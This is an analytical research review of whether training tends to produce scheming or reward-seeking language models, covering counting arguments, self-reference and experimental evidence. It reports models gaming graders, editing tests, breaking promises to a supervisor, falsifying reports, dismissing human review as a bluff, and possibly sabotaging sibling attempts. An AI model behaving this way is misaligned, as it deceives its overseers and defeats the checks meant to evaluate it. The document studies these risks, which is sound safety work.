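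### Whether counting goals tells us anything

Much of the case for expecting schemers now depends on how many goals could motivate scheming rather than on how simple any of those goals is.

Belrose and Pope think the number of goals is no evidence. They apply the counting argument to a case where we know the answer. Researchers trained a network on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, so a network could in principle compute any of 19,999^(100,000,000) functions. Almost all the functions that fit the 992 training problems get nearly everything else wrong. Counting functions would therefore suggest that the network will fail on new problems, but networks trained this way do generalize.

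This is true even though networks can fail on new data. Researchers have deliberately trained classifiers that were nearly perfect on their training data but less than 53% accurate on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Some of these classifiers had weights close to those of a network that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favor some. Its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we say that the coding agent either wants reward or doesn't, the principle gives a 50% chance that it wants reward. If we list reward as one of a million possible goals, the chance falls to one in a million.

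Carlsmith replied in a comment on the essay. He agrees that training may actively favor some kinds of goal, so he doesn't conclude that training will probably produce a schemer just because schemers are more numerous. He claims that schemers deserve substantial weight while we know little about what training favors. If Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it's reasonable to think he may well have eaten Chinese food. If we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses, this shouldn't much change what we think about his dinner.

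On this view, networks' success at generalizing is like Bob's golf. It counts against schemers only if whatever makes training favor generalization also makes it disfavor scheming. An obvious candidate is a bias toward simple functions, but then the question is again whether schemers' goals are simpler. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about what training favors would quickly outweigh any count.

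The analogy is a good reply to the claim that counts never matter. It is less helpful for goals because a town has an agreed list of restaurants, but nobody has an agreed list of a network's goals. We could count reward as one goal, or we could separately count the number of tests passed, the reward model's score, the number in the log and the number used in the update. Counting them separately would raise the share of goals about the model's own training without any change to the network.

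### Weighing goals by complexity

Several commenters on the essay thought it attacked an argument that few had made. One pointed out that nearly all the earlier arguments are stated in terms of complexity and bits. Those arguments give more weight to goals that take less information to specify, whereas a uniform measure weights all goals equally. A defender of the essay answered that Hubinger had called his own argument a counting argument.

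Hubinger explains in the comments how counting relates to complexity. If someone writes an endless program by tossing a coin for each bit, a behavior that needs only the first n bits to be fixed has a probability of 2^(−n), whatever the later bits are. Memorizing every answer requires fixing far more bits than a general rule for addition does, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks will generalize.

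He then applies it to goals. Let a be the number of bits needed to specify the simplest aligned goal, l the number needed to say that a goal is long-term, and b the number needed to say which long-term goal it is. If a = 15, l = 10 and b = 20, the aligned goal is 2^15 = 32,768 times as likely as any one schemer's goal, which takes 30 bits. But schemers as a group are 2^5 = 32 times as likely as the aligned goal, because almost any long-term goal will do and so only the first 10 bits need to be fixed.

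This calculation makes the comparison by addition, but it relies on two further assumptions. The first is that nearly every way of filling in the last 20 bits gives a goal that motivates scheming. If only one in 64 did, schemers would be half as likely as the aligned goal instead of 32 times as likely. The second is that schemers compete with only one goal. A commenter noted that a world model may contain many things that correlate extremely closely with reward, and Hubinger agreed that this complicates the picture. With 32 such goals of 15 bits each, those goals together would be as likely as the schemers. Some of the 32 would be about grading and others about the task, so we can't tell from this calculation which of those is easier to form.

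Belrose replied that this measure isn't indifferent, since it strongly favors short programs, and that nothing shows it applies to neural networks. Hubinger regards it as a rough approximation. He would be happy to count settings of a network's actual weights instead, but he doesn't think anyone understands them well enough. This lack of understanding seems to be the main obstacle. The coin-tossing calculation shows that a consistent counting argument is possible, but we don't know a, l and b for any real network, or whether its goals come in separable pieces like these.

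### Whether a network has a goal component

Belrose and Pope think that networks are unlikely to develop one part that stores a goal and another that pursues whatever goal is stored. People often picture this structure when they imagine training changing a model's goal from coins to reward. Belrose and Pope reason that a part that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current one. A network that only has to do well on its training tasks can drop that information and specialize.

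They add that a system as a whole may not pursue its objective even when that objective is explicit. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to propose surgical plans and a classifier to pick the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the model proposes enough plans, the classifier will probably pick one that exploits its mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than a clever plot to prevent lawsuits.

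Belrose later explained that this part of the essay was a fallback. If the principle of indifference is wrong, the counting argument fails no matter what goals are. But the philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the principle holds for fundamental variables, meaning those that explain the others. If a goal in a slot explained all of a network's behavior, it might be legitimate to count goals but not behaviors. Denying that there is a slot rules out this defense of the counting argument.

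Belrose and Pope themselves see talk about goals as a way of describing patterns of behavior. When a frog snaps at flies, they think there is no further fact about whether it is aiming at flies or at small black dots. If that is right, asking whether the coding agent wants correct code or a high score means asking what it would do when the two conflict. Developers still need to know the answer, but it's no longer clear that comparing the lengths of two pointers is a way to find it.

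Carlsmith thinks this view overlooks how representations of goals can explain behavior. If someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there, their representation of that goal helps explain the purchase. An AI that reasons the same way would have goals in a fairly ordinary sense. He grants that scheming becomes a far stranger hypothesis if models have goals only in a much thinner sense.

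Carlsmith's report distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, with a separate slot and engine, from a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires. He suspects that humans are somewhere in between. We can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but we also reach for a cookie just because we walked past the jar. He leaves open where AIs will fall and asks which goals they would have if they were goal-directed enough for the question to make sense.

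This messiness is a problem for his own estimate that redirecting a clean engine takes 50 parameters. He describes two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. One loves animals and plans to donate his wages to help them, while the other enjoys the work. The animal lover will probably do the job worse, because he is gentler with the animals and the work horrifies him. The difference between the two men is spread through their habits and feelings, so no single pointer could capture it. By the same reasoning, an agent that had learned to work for the user might need many changes before it worked for the grader, such as in which files it reads first and what it checks before it finishes. The number of parameters that had to change would then depend on the agent's existing habits, and could be far more than 50.

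Some recent evidence suggests that networks represent what they are about to do separately from how they will do it. In language models that write code, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) identified a set of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) whose output represents the next sub-goal. This output could make a model carry out the same sub-goal in a different programming language. A probe could also describe the sub-goal in plain words from this output, several tokens before the model began the relevant code.

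A powerful probe might compute the plan itself instead of reading it from the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) guards against this by requiring its probe to predict all of an agent's moves at once, so that it can't use earlier predictions to construct later ones. The test in a second programming language is more convincing on this point, because in that test the representation changes the model's own behavior.

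These findings count against the claim that networks contain nothing like a goal slot. But the slot they suggest holds the next step of a task, and the model updates it as it works. The slot could hold "sort the list" whether the model was sorting for the user or for the grader.

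## What it takes for a network to refer to itself

To sort a list for the grader, an agent needs more than a concept of grading. It has to care about the score of the list it is sorting now, not the scores of lists that other copies of it may be sorting at the same time. Describing one instance among a million similar ones takes about 20 bits, which could make the goal far less likely to form, though a network may not need a description to refer to itself.

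### Why a complete description leaves out "me"

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. Then Perry realized that he was that shopper, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but his behavior changed when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

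Perry argues that no description can replace "I" in this explanation. If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, which brings "I" back in. The same is true of "the only bearded philosopher in this shop". Even if that description were false because he had shaved and forgotten, he would still have been right that he was making a mess. Seeing his own reflection might not have helped either, since he could have taken it for another shopper and pushed his cart faster to catch up.

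David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and neither could find out by learning more facts about the world. Lewis compares impersonal knowledge to a map with no dot marking "location of this map". You can't use the map to find out where you are, even though it contains no errors.

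A coding agent could likewise know the company's whole schedule, including that instance 417,002 is in training and instance 417,003 is working for a customer, and still not know which of them it is.

Some philosophers deny that "I" raises a special problem, and treat these puzzles as cases of a more general one. Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that there are, at least in the sense he meant. His original solution, which is useful here whoever is right, separates the state a believer is in from what the believer thereby believes. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, and it leads each to look in their own cart, although each has a belief about a different person. Likewise, one set of weights can make each of a million copies of a network pursue its own score.

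### Describing a self or using a position

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, lists three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its goal depends only on what it perceives.
- Its goal is about the world and contains a detailed description of the agent.
- It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

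A detailed description fixed in a language model's weights can single out the model, but it can't make each copy selfish, since every copy has the same weights. Suppose training somehow wrote "raise the score of instance 417,002" into the weights of a model with a million copies. All of them would try to help instance 417,002, and all but one would neglect the task they were working on. Training would quickly remove this goal.

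A goal that depends on perception avoids this problem because it uses the agent's position. A thermostat regulates the room it is in without storing anything about which room that is. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay compares this to an address in a computer's memory, which leads to different data if it is copied to another computer but to the same data if the whole computer is moved to another room. Likewise, the coin agent that learned to step left or right headed for the coin in its own room, and nothing in its network represented which agent it was.

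If a network narrows its concern gradually, the 20 bits can come from observations. If each yes-or-no observation rules out half of the remaining instances, 20 observations reduce a million instances to about one. A language model gets these observations from the user's message, the files and the date in its input, so it can distinguish itself from other copies without storing that information in its weights.

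An agent can even be completely selfish without being able to represent itself. The theoretical agent AIXI tries to maximize a reward that it receives as an input. Another commenter on the essay points out that AIXI considers only computable models of the world, and since AIXI itself is uncomputable, none of those models can contain it.

But copying creates a difficulty for positional goals. In one commenter's example, an agent is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent would prefer that the two units be chosen. But if the copy is selfish in the same way, it will take the one unit for itself. The agent therefore has a reason to change its goal before it is copied, so that it cares about both copies.

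Companies routinely run many copies of a language model, but the model doesn't normally get to revise its goals before it is copied. Training revises those goals, and whether it makes copies care about one another depends on how developers reward them.

### When reward is never an input

AIXI receives its reward as an input, so it can pursue whatever number arrives in that position. The coding agent may never read its reward, in which case it can't pursue the reward this way.

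Its goal could instead combine a concept with a position. The agent has to take the concept of reward from its world model, along with some way to predict what will score well. By the earlier rough estimate, pointing to that concept takes about 20 bits, and Hubinger's point that "reward" can refer to several things applies here. But the "my" in "my reward" can be positional. The agent can predict how the grader would score the code it is writing without first working out which of a million instances it is.

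The goal of following instructions has the same structure. The agent needs a concept of carrying out a request, and it can pick out the right request because the text is in its input. The agent can use position for the indexical part of either goal, so the difficulty of referring to itself doesn't favor one over the other.

An agent needs indexical beliefs to act on any goal, even one that contains no indexical, such as "as many gold coins as possible exist". Perry describes a hiker who wants to leave the wilderness and knows the way out from Gilmore Lake because he wrote the guidebook. He is standing at Gilmore Lake but stays there because he isn't sure which lake it is. He sets off only when he comes to believe "this is the Mt. Tallac trail". Similarly, an agent that wants gold coins has to know what it can do from where it is, so it needs much of the same ability to locate itself as an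 agent with a goal about itself.

An agent can see the user's request, but it never observes its reward, so it has to predict reward in order to pursue it. Test results are an intermediate case, because an agent that runs its own tests can read whether they pass. If training turns visible things into goals more easily, it favors both "do what this message asks" and "make these tests pass" over "get a high reward". Making tests pass is close to a goal about grading, so the advantage doesn't go to goals about the outside world in general.

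A model that wants reward also has to judge whether it will get any, which depends on an indexical belief, "I am in training now". Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, distinguishes models that always act on the possibility that they are in training from models whose other motives gain influence when they think they have been deployed. A model of the first type would do better in training, since it never reduces its effort because it has mistaken training for deployment. It also doesn't need to decide which of the two it is in. But Mallen thinks the pressure toward this behavior may be weak if a model is never as confident during training that it is deployed as it will be in actual deployment.

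### Which "me"?

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers several candidates for what a language model's self could be. The self might be the underlying model, which runs as many instances at once. It might also exist only within a single conversation, active whenever the user writes and dormant in between. In the exchanges the essay examines, the model's "I" sometimes refers to the source of an earlier statement in the same conversation, and sometimes to something that must extend beyond that conversation.

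Goals about these selves lead to different behavior. Mallen describes three kinds of fitness-seeker, which match some of the candidates:

| What "me" refers to | A goal about it | Mallen's term | How the network could pick it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| This action | High rewards from this action onward | Return-on-the-action seeker | By position |
| This episode | High reward on the current episode | Reward-on-the-episode seeker | By position, with some idea of which actions share the reward |
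| This running copy | This copy keeps running | None | By position |
| These weights, or certain patterns of computation in them | They shape what the model does in deployment | Deployment influence seeker | By knowing which model it is |
| The character the model plays | The assistant keeps its personality | None | By a concept of that character |

One running copy of a model can take part in more than one episode. Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which need not be one conversation. Suppose developers ask the coding agent to check its own work, and reward the check separately. The same copy does both jobs, but in different episodes. An agent that cares only about reward on the current episode would then expose its own earlier cheating if the check rewarded that. Separate copies have even less reason to protect one another. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking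 AIs* expects that one reward-seeking instance would readily report another to gain reward.

A deployment influence seeker needs more self-knowledge than agents that care about an action or an episode. Suppose it reads a memo announcing that the company will withdraw M-4 next month. If it is M-4 but doesn't know this, it is like Perry before he looked in his own cart, and it has no reason to act. Developers can easily supply this information, and often do, by stating a model's name in its instructions or training it to give its name when users ask. But an agent that wants a high score on its current task doesn't need to know which model it is.

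A model that knows its name may still not know what has to survive for its goal to be met. According to Redwood Research, a deployment influence seeker cares about whether its current cognitive patterns are selected. If further training replaced those patterns, its goal would fail even if the company still called the model M-4.

The character can also mislead us about the goal. Mallen describes a possible AI that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has learned in training to believe that users want whatever gets rewarded. It would act mostly like a reward-seeker, even though its goal would be about users. Mallen suggests it might behave better if someone convinced it that the user didn't want what the grader rewards.

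### Where training can't tell these selves apart

In basic policy-gradient training, the update strengthens each action in proportion to its return. If the action happens at time t, its return is

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

where r_t is the reward at time t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight.

Language models usually receive a single reward, R, at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has the same return, G_t = R. An agent that cares only about the return on its current action will therefore act like one that cares about reward on the whole episode. Discounting multiplies R by a power of γ, which doesn't change which action is best unless the action changes how long the episode lasts.

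The two agents can behave differently if there are several rewards. Suppose the coding agent writes a plan and then writes code, and the grader later scores both and credits each score to the step that produced it. While writing code, the agent can touch up the plan, which would raise the plan's score by 0.4 but lower the code's score by 0.2. An agent that wants the highest total would do this, because the total rises by 0.2. An agent that cares only about the return on its current action would not, because the plan's score belongs to an earlier step and its own return falls by 0.2. The update also depends on that return, so training would favor leaving the plan alone.

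Mallen adds that common features of training can produce such differences by accident. Some algorithms limit how much each update can change an action's probability, typically to around 20%. Beyond that limit, more return no longer brings more reinforcement. This might favor a pattern that tries to maximize its future influence over one that tries to maximize return, although a pattern that doesn't pursue very high returns would also do well. He finds goals about single actions somewhat less plausible if each action is one token, or piece of a word, because the network can do only limited computation for each token.

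Training may also fail to distinguish the goal of raising the model's own score from the goal of raising scores in general, whoever earns them. If each copy of the model works alone and can affect only its own score, both goals lead to the same behavior.

GRPO, a common method for training language models, could separate selfishness from concern for every copy's score, because it compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so each successful attempt is 0.5 above it. If one successful attempt could sabotage the other, the scores would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the remaining success would be 0.75 above the new average of 0.25. Training would reinforce it more strongly, although total reward had fallen by half. Mallen says that training would select for such sabotage if an attempt discovered a way to do it. If developers keep the attempts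 isolated, however, no attempt can sabotage another, and the data gives no reason to favor selfishness.

There is a similar ambiguity between reward and influence, because getting a high reward during reinforcement learning usually also reinforces the model's current patterns. The difference may first appear in a test that honestly offers the model high reward for harmful behavior. Mallen thinks a model that has always pursued reward could just as naturally decline the offer as accept it and treat as irrelevant that, this time, something other than reward will determine whether its patterns survive.

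So reward alone often doesn't determine which self a goal is about. If training more easily forms goals that need little self-knowledge, it should produce goals about the action or the episode more readily than goals about the weights. Mallen gives a reason to expect the opposite. Wanting to be selected could arise from a wider range of selection pressures, including inspections before release. Nobody has compared the strength of these effects.

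### Whether models represent themselves

A model that already has a compact concept of itself could use it in a goal without having to learn much more. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) looked for such a concept in a small chat model. They found the model could reliably tell its own writing from human writing, while the base model, which had only been pretrained, could not. They think the chat model probably relied on experience with its own outputs during later training.

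They then identified a direction in the model's activations that was more active when the model correctly recognized its own text. Adding or subtracting this direction while the model wrote could make it claim or disclaim authorship. Applying it while the model read could make the model believe or disbelieve that it had written an arbitrary text.

This shows that a single direction can control whether a model treats a text as its own. The concept it represents could partly be "text in the style of the assistant", because a model can tell its own writing from a human's more easily than from another chatbot's. The experiment also doesn't establish whether "I" means the weights, the copy or the assistant character. The concept seems to form after pretraining, so it may not have been available when the earliest goals formed.

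More recent experiments test whether models can detect what is happening inside them. In "concept injection", researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a running network and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method and concluded that current models have at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best. Such injections never occur in ordinary use, however, so the result may not carry over to more natural settings.

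In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model detected only 0.3% of injections and answered that nothing had happened in the rest. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

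They also measured how much the model's answers revealed about which of nine concepts they had injected. The document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfectly identifying one of nine equally likely concepts would require log₂(9) ≈ 3.17 bits, so with the document the model conveyed about a third of the available information. Even without the document, the researchers found clear signs of detection in the model's internal activations, though these signs weakened in the final layers. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it lacks information about itself.

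An injected concept might also make the surrounding text seem odd, and the model could report that oddness without examining its own state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Lederman and Mahowald suggesting that this explains some of the behavior but not all of it. It also cites Rivera and Africa, who gave models a small amount of extra training to detect injections. Their best results were 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct identification of concepts that had not appeared in that training, with no false alarms. The ability therefore seems easy to strengthen once a model has been through its main training.

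But detecting an injected concept doesn't require a concept of oneself. A network can read its own activations by position, much as a thermostat reads its own thermometer. These experiments are better evidence that networks can use information about their own states than that they represent which model or copy they are.

### Having a self-concept and caring about it

Lewis's example of the two gods shows that knowing about oneself is separate from having preferences about oneself. Each god could want the world to be exactly as it is without caring which god he is. If one learned that he lived on the tallest mountain, he could still not care whether he lived there. A language model might likewise know its name, recognize its own writing and detect changes in its activations, while caring only about the user's code. Conversely, AIXI pursues its own reward but cannot represent itself.

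A self-concept could be useful to a model that has no goal about itself. The coding agent works better if it knows which tools it can use and which changes it has already made, and training should reward that knowledge whether the agent cares about the user or the grader. Once the concept exists, a pointer to it may be no harder to form than a pointer to gold coins. But we can't tell from the concept's existence whether training added that pointer.

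*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) studies whether changing what a model states about itself also changes how it tends to behave. The researchers train models on five ideas of what "I" refers to: the weights, the running instance, the model family, a goal, or a set of preferences. Each idea comes with criteria for when that self persists and when it ceases to exist.

Even if it does, that could be because the model is playing the part its description gives it. A more direct test would use a direction like the one Ackerman and Panickssery found, which changed what a model claimed and believed about authorship. Researchers could let an agent choose between raising its own score and raising another copy's score by more, then strengthen or weaken the direction and see whether the choice changes.

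## What experiments show about goals that track the grader

Researchers can also investigate a model's goals by changing what it believes its grader rewards. Suppose the coding agent puts text in single quotes because its grader gave that style higher scores. The agent may have learned a habit of using single quotes, or it may have a pointer to whatever the grader rewards, along with a belief that this grader rewards single quotes. Both versions write the same code. But if researchers convince the agent that its grader now rewards double quotes, the version with the habit should keep using single quotes, while the version with the pointer should switch.

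### A model trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a goal that tracks the grader so that other researchers could practice finding it. They invented 52 biases and attributed them to the reward models that AI companies use. One invented bias was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense in the dish.

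The team first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on fake research papers, memos and blog posts that described all 52 biases. The model learned about the biases but exploited them about as rarely as before. The team then trained it to exploit 47 of them, using example responses followed by reinforcement learning. They removed any example in which one of the other five biases could have applied, and left those five out of the reward.

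After this training, the model also exploited the other five biases much more often, including a supposed preference for poems that end by discussing themselves. Practice at adding chocolate to recipes shouldn't teach a model to write such poems, so the result is hard to explain as 47 separate habits. The model did these things much less often when the researchers repeated the training without the fake documents, which is evidence against a general tendency toward odd behavior as the explanation.

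The model might also have learned to do whatever was on one particular list, since the documents traced all 52 biases to the same fictional Oxford study. To test this, the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, and asked about a different article. One new bias was a liking for blocks of computer code, and the model put a pointless one in an answer about solar panels. The researchers also tried articles that attributed biases to other groups, such as mathematicians. Before the model learned to exploit the 47 biases, it was about equally likely to act on a bias whoever the article attributed it to. Afterwards, it was more likely to act on a bias attributed to reward models.

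So this model does seem to have had a pointer to a described grader. Marks and colleagues call this a *de dicto* desire, the philosophers' term for wanting whatever fits a description rather than the particular things that happen to fit it.

But the design gave a pointer an unusually large advantage over separate drives. On the earlier rough estimate of 40 bits per narrow drive, 47 drives would take 1,880 bits, compared with about 20 for a single pointer. The mistakes of real graders may not share such a simple description. The pointer also didn't have to be about the model itself, because the documents described reward models in general, and a model could do what reward models score highly without having its own score as a goal.

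One auditor found a possible connection to the model's concept of itself. When the auditor entered a sentence about the assistant being an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", a feature for reward-model biases activated. However, the fake documents often discussed AI models and concerning behavior, so the feature may have responded only to the topic.

Four teams tried to work out what the model was doing. The three that had its weights and training data found the fake documents. The fourth could only talk to the model and never found the explanation. Among other difficulties, it couldn't rule out that developers had trained each odd behavior directly. Unless investigators can change the model's beliefs about its grader or know something about its training, a goal that tracks the grader can look just like a long list of habits.

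### Setting the grader against the user

Telling a model what graders like may also change its beliefs about what other people like. If a model's goal is to please users, telling it that graders prefer double quotes might lead it to infer that users do too, and to switch for that reason.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, describes a similar problem in early trials. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading documents in which EU law favored list comprehensions (a compact alternative to loops in Python), the model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and wrote comprehensions.

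The researchers' solution was to give two authorities opposite preferences. They trained two copies of a model on fake documents. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader likes single quotes and users like double quotes, and the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Here is what different models should do:

| What determines the model's choice | Grader likes single, users like double | Grader likes double, users like single |
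|---|---|---|
| A habit of using single quotes | Single | Single |
| A pointer to what the grader rewards | Single | Double |
| A pointer to what users want | Double | Single |

The "grader gap" is how often the first copy uses single quotes minus how often the second does. The gap is zero for a pure habit, 100 percentage points for a pure pointer to the grader, and −100 for a pure pointer to users.

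The gap doesn't show whether a model wants the grader's approval as an end or as a means. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) counts both as reward-seeking, so a schemer and a model that wants reward for its own sake could have the same gap.

The researchers used documents because models can distrust what they read in a prompt. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. A reward-seeking model might do the same if it expected the test to reward loyalty to users.

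Each set of about 4,600 documents described one authority's preference. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preference, because a model might then imitate that AI. The study covered three choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law that served as a control. That gave six pairs of authorities, each with three style choices and two directions, so the researchers trained 36 models for each version of o3 they tested.

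They first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified all three. On list comprehensions, the version meant to please the grader favored it over users by 81 points. But on three other kinds of coding task, the version meant to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader. This is plausible, because the training did move the model toward users, though not far enough.

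### The grader gap in o3 and in models that cheat

The main test used four checkpoints from a training run that aimed to make OpenAI's o3 more capable and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, grew between the first and last checkpoints, whether the grader was set against users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less.

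On short Python problems, the increase was clear for all three opponents. On programming exercises that required the model to work as an agent, the researchers estimated only a 60% to 81% probability of any increase, depending on the opponent. On tasks with an ethical dilemma, they estimated a 17% probability that the gap against users had grown.

The study also tested whether beliefs about the grader affect honesty. In one task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish, but it can get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The documents set a grader that rewards finishing the task against leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise in these proportions of attempts:

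| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second, and the late checkpoint's odds were about 68 times as high.

Documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task barely changed the late checkpoint's behavior, because the checkpoint already broke its promise in most attempts. Its behavior did change when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though it also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model has to falsify reports to regulators to succeed.

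This trend is consistent with the toy model of reward reasoning, which predicts that varied training spreads such reasoning. The study doesn't test that model, though, because it didn't vary the number of training environments.

The researchers also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On list comprehensions, ordinary gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 percentage points in the grader's favor, while the version that cheated had a gap of 86. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain this, because editing tests has nothing to do with list comprehensions. In Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, although that model had also learned to edit tests. So learning to cheat doesn't always make a model much more sensitive to its grader. (Documents about OpenAI may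 also have meant less to Kimi, which a different company developed.)

The researchers considered whether o3's later checkpoints simply thought about the documents more. They compared the longest chains of thought on ten of the 14 tasks. The late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims in about 11% of them, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint. The gap still grew when they counted only attempts in which the model correctly recalled a preference. But on each of those ten tasks, this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts, so the check relies on a small and unusual sample.

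The evidence of growth during training also comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers said that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which could more easily detect the false claims.

Another explanation is that the model's goal is to do correct work, and it treats the grader as the best authority on what is correct. The study doesn't rule this out, because it compared the grader only with users, the leadership and EU law. Such a goal could explain why a model follows the grader on quotation marks. It is a less natural explanation for the broken promises, since in one transcript the late checkpoint described its own plan as "explicit deception".

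In the same transcript, the model reasoned that if it admitted failure, the tests would fail and the grader would mark it down. It had learned about graders in general and applied this knowledge to the answer it was writing. This self-reference requires only the model's position as the writer of the answer, so it doesn't show that the model had a detailed concept of which model or copy it was.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, quoted by a commenter on the study, describes the effects of weakening a model's internal representation of being graded. This lowered the model's reward and reduced some rewarded habits, mostly in style and presentation. But most of the awareness of grading seemed to be a passive belief that grading would happen, and weakening it caused no serious increase in misaligned behavior. A concept of the grader can therefore affect what a model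 does without controlling most of its behavior.

### Reward as an end or as a means

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gave checkpoints from o3's training a much simpler choice and measured how often they followed a stray tag about reward instead of the prompt's instruction. For example, the prompt might ask for an even number but also contain a tag suggesting that odd numbers earn reward.

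The researchers tried several versions to see whether the model was just reacting to an obvious hint. It didn't follow the tag when they replaced "reward" with a word like "cost" or "loss", but as training went on, it increasingly followed tags with words like "score" and "grade". The late checkpoint even decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language notoriously hard to read. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt explained that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning. In one case it concluded that the threat of review was probably a bluff.

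These results suggest that the model was responding to the idea of reward. They are weaker evidence about what it believed, because the tag was in the prompt and the model could interpret it in several ways. For example, it might have inferred that the developers really wanted it to follow the tag.

It's even less clear why the model wanted reward. One of the researchers recalled that people often saw the model as "just" seeking reward on the current episode, and therefore less worrying. The researcher thought the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is".

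A commenter disagreed, arguing that a model that openly takes such obvious bait probably cares only about its current reward, because a schemer or a model that wanted influence in deployment would avoid revealing itself.

The researcher gave several reasons to doubt this. The model had received no safety training, so it had little reason to think that seeking reward would count against it. A schemer might also correctly expect that developers wouldn't do expensive retraining over a toy test. And if a long-term goal had led the model to seek reward, the model might later do so out of habit, without thinking about the goal.

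The commenter's argument would be strong for a capable schemer that expected to lose something by being caught, but nobody showed that this model expected that. The researcher also doubted that the model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it couldn't yet do long tasks. The model's limited abilities make scheming less likely, but the number test adds little support for that conclusion.

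### The measured cost of a disposition

These experiments show which goals affect behavior after training, but they don't measure how easily one goal forms compared with another. The closest measurement concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns to do one harmful thing, such as giving bad medical advice, becomes harmful in many unrelated situations.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Anna Soligo, Ed Turner and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. The researchers wanted to know why training made the model misaligned in general when it could have made it harmful only on medical questions.

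Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not prevent general misalignment, even when only a sixth of the data was bad. Penalizing the model for answering non-medical questions differently from the original model worked. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to general ones.

The researchers compared the two solutions in three ways:

- *Efficiency* is how low the loss on the training examples gets for a given size of change to the model. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change.
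- *Stability* is how well a solution withstands random disturbance. The researchers replaced the learned change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets the amount of noise. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution.
- They also removed the penalty and continued training. The narrow solution turned back into the general one.

The results were the same whether the learned change was a single direction added to the model's activations or a small set of extra weights.

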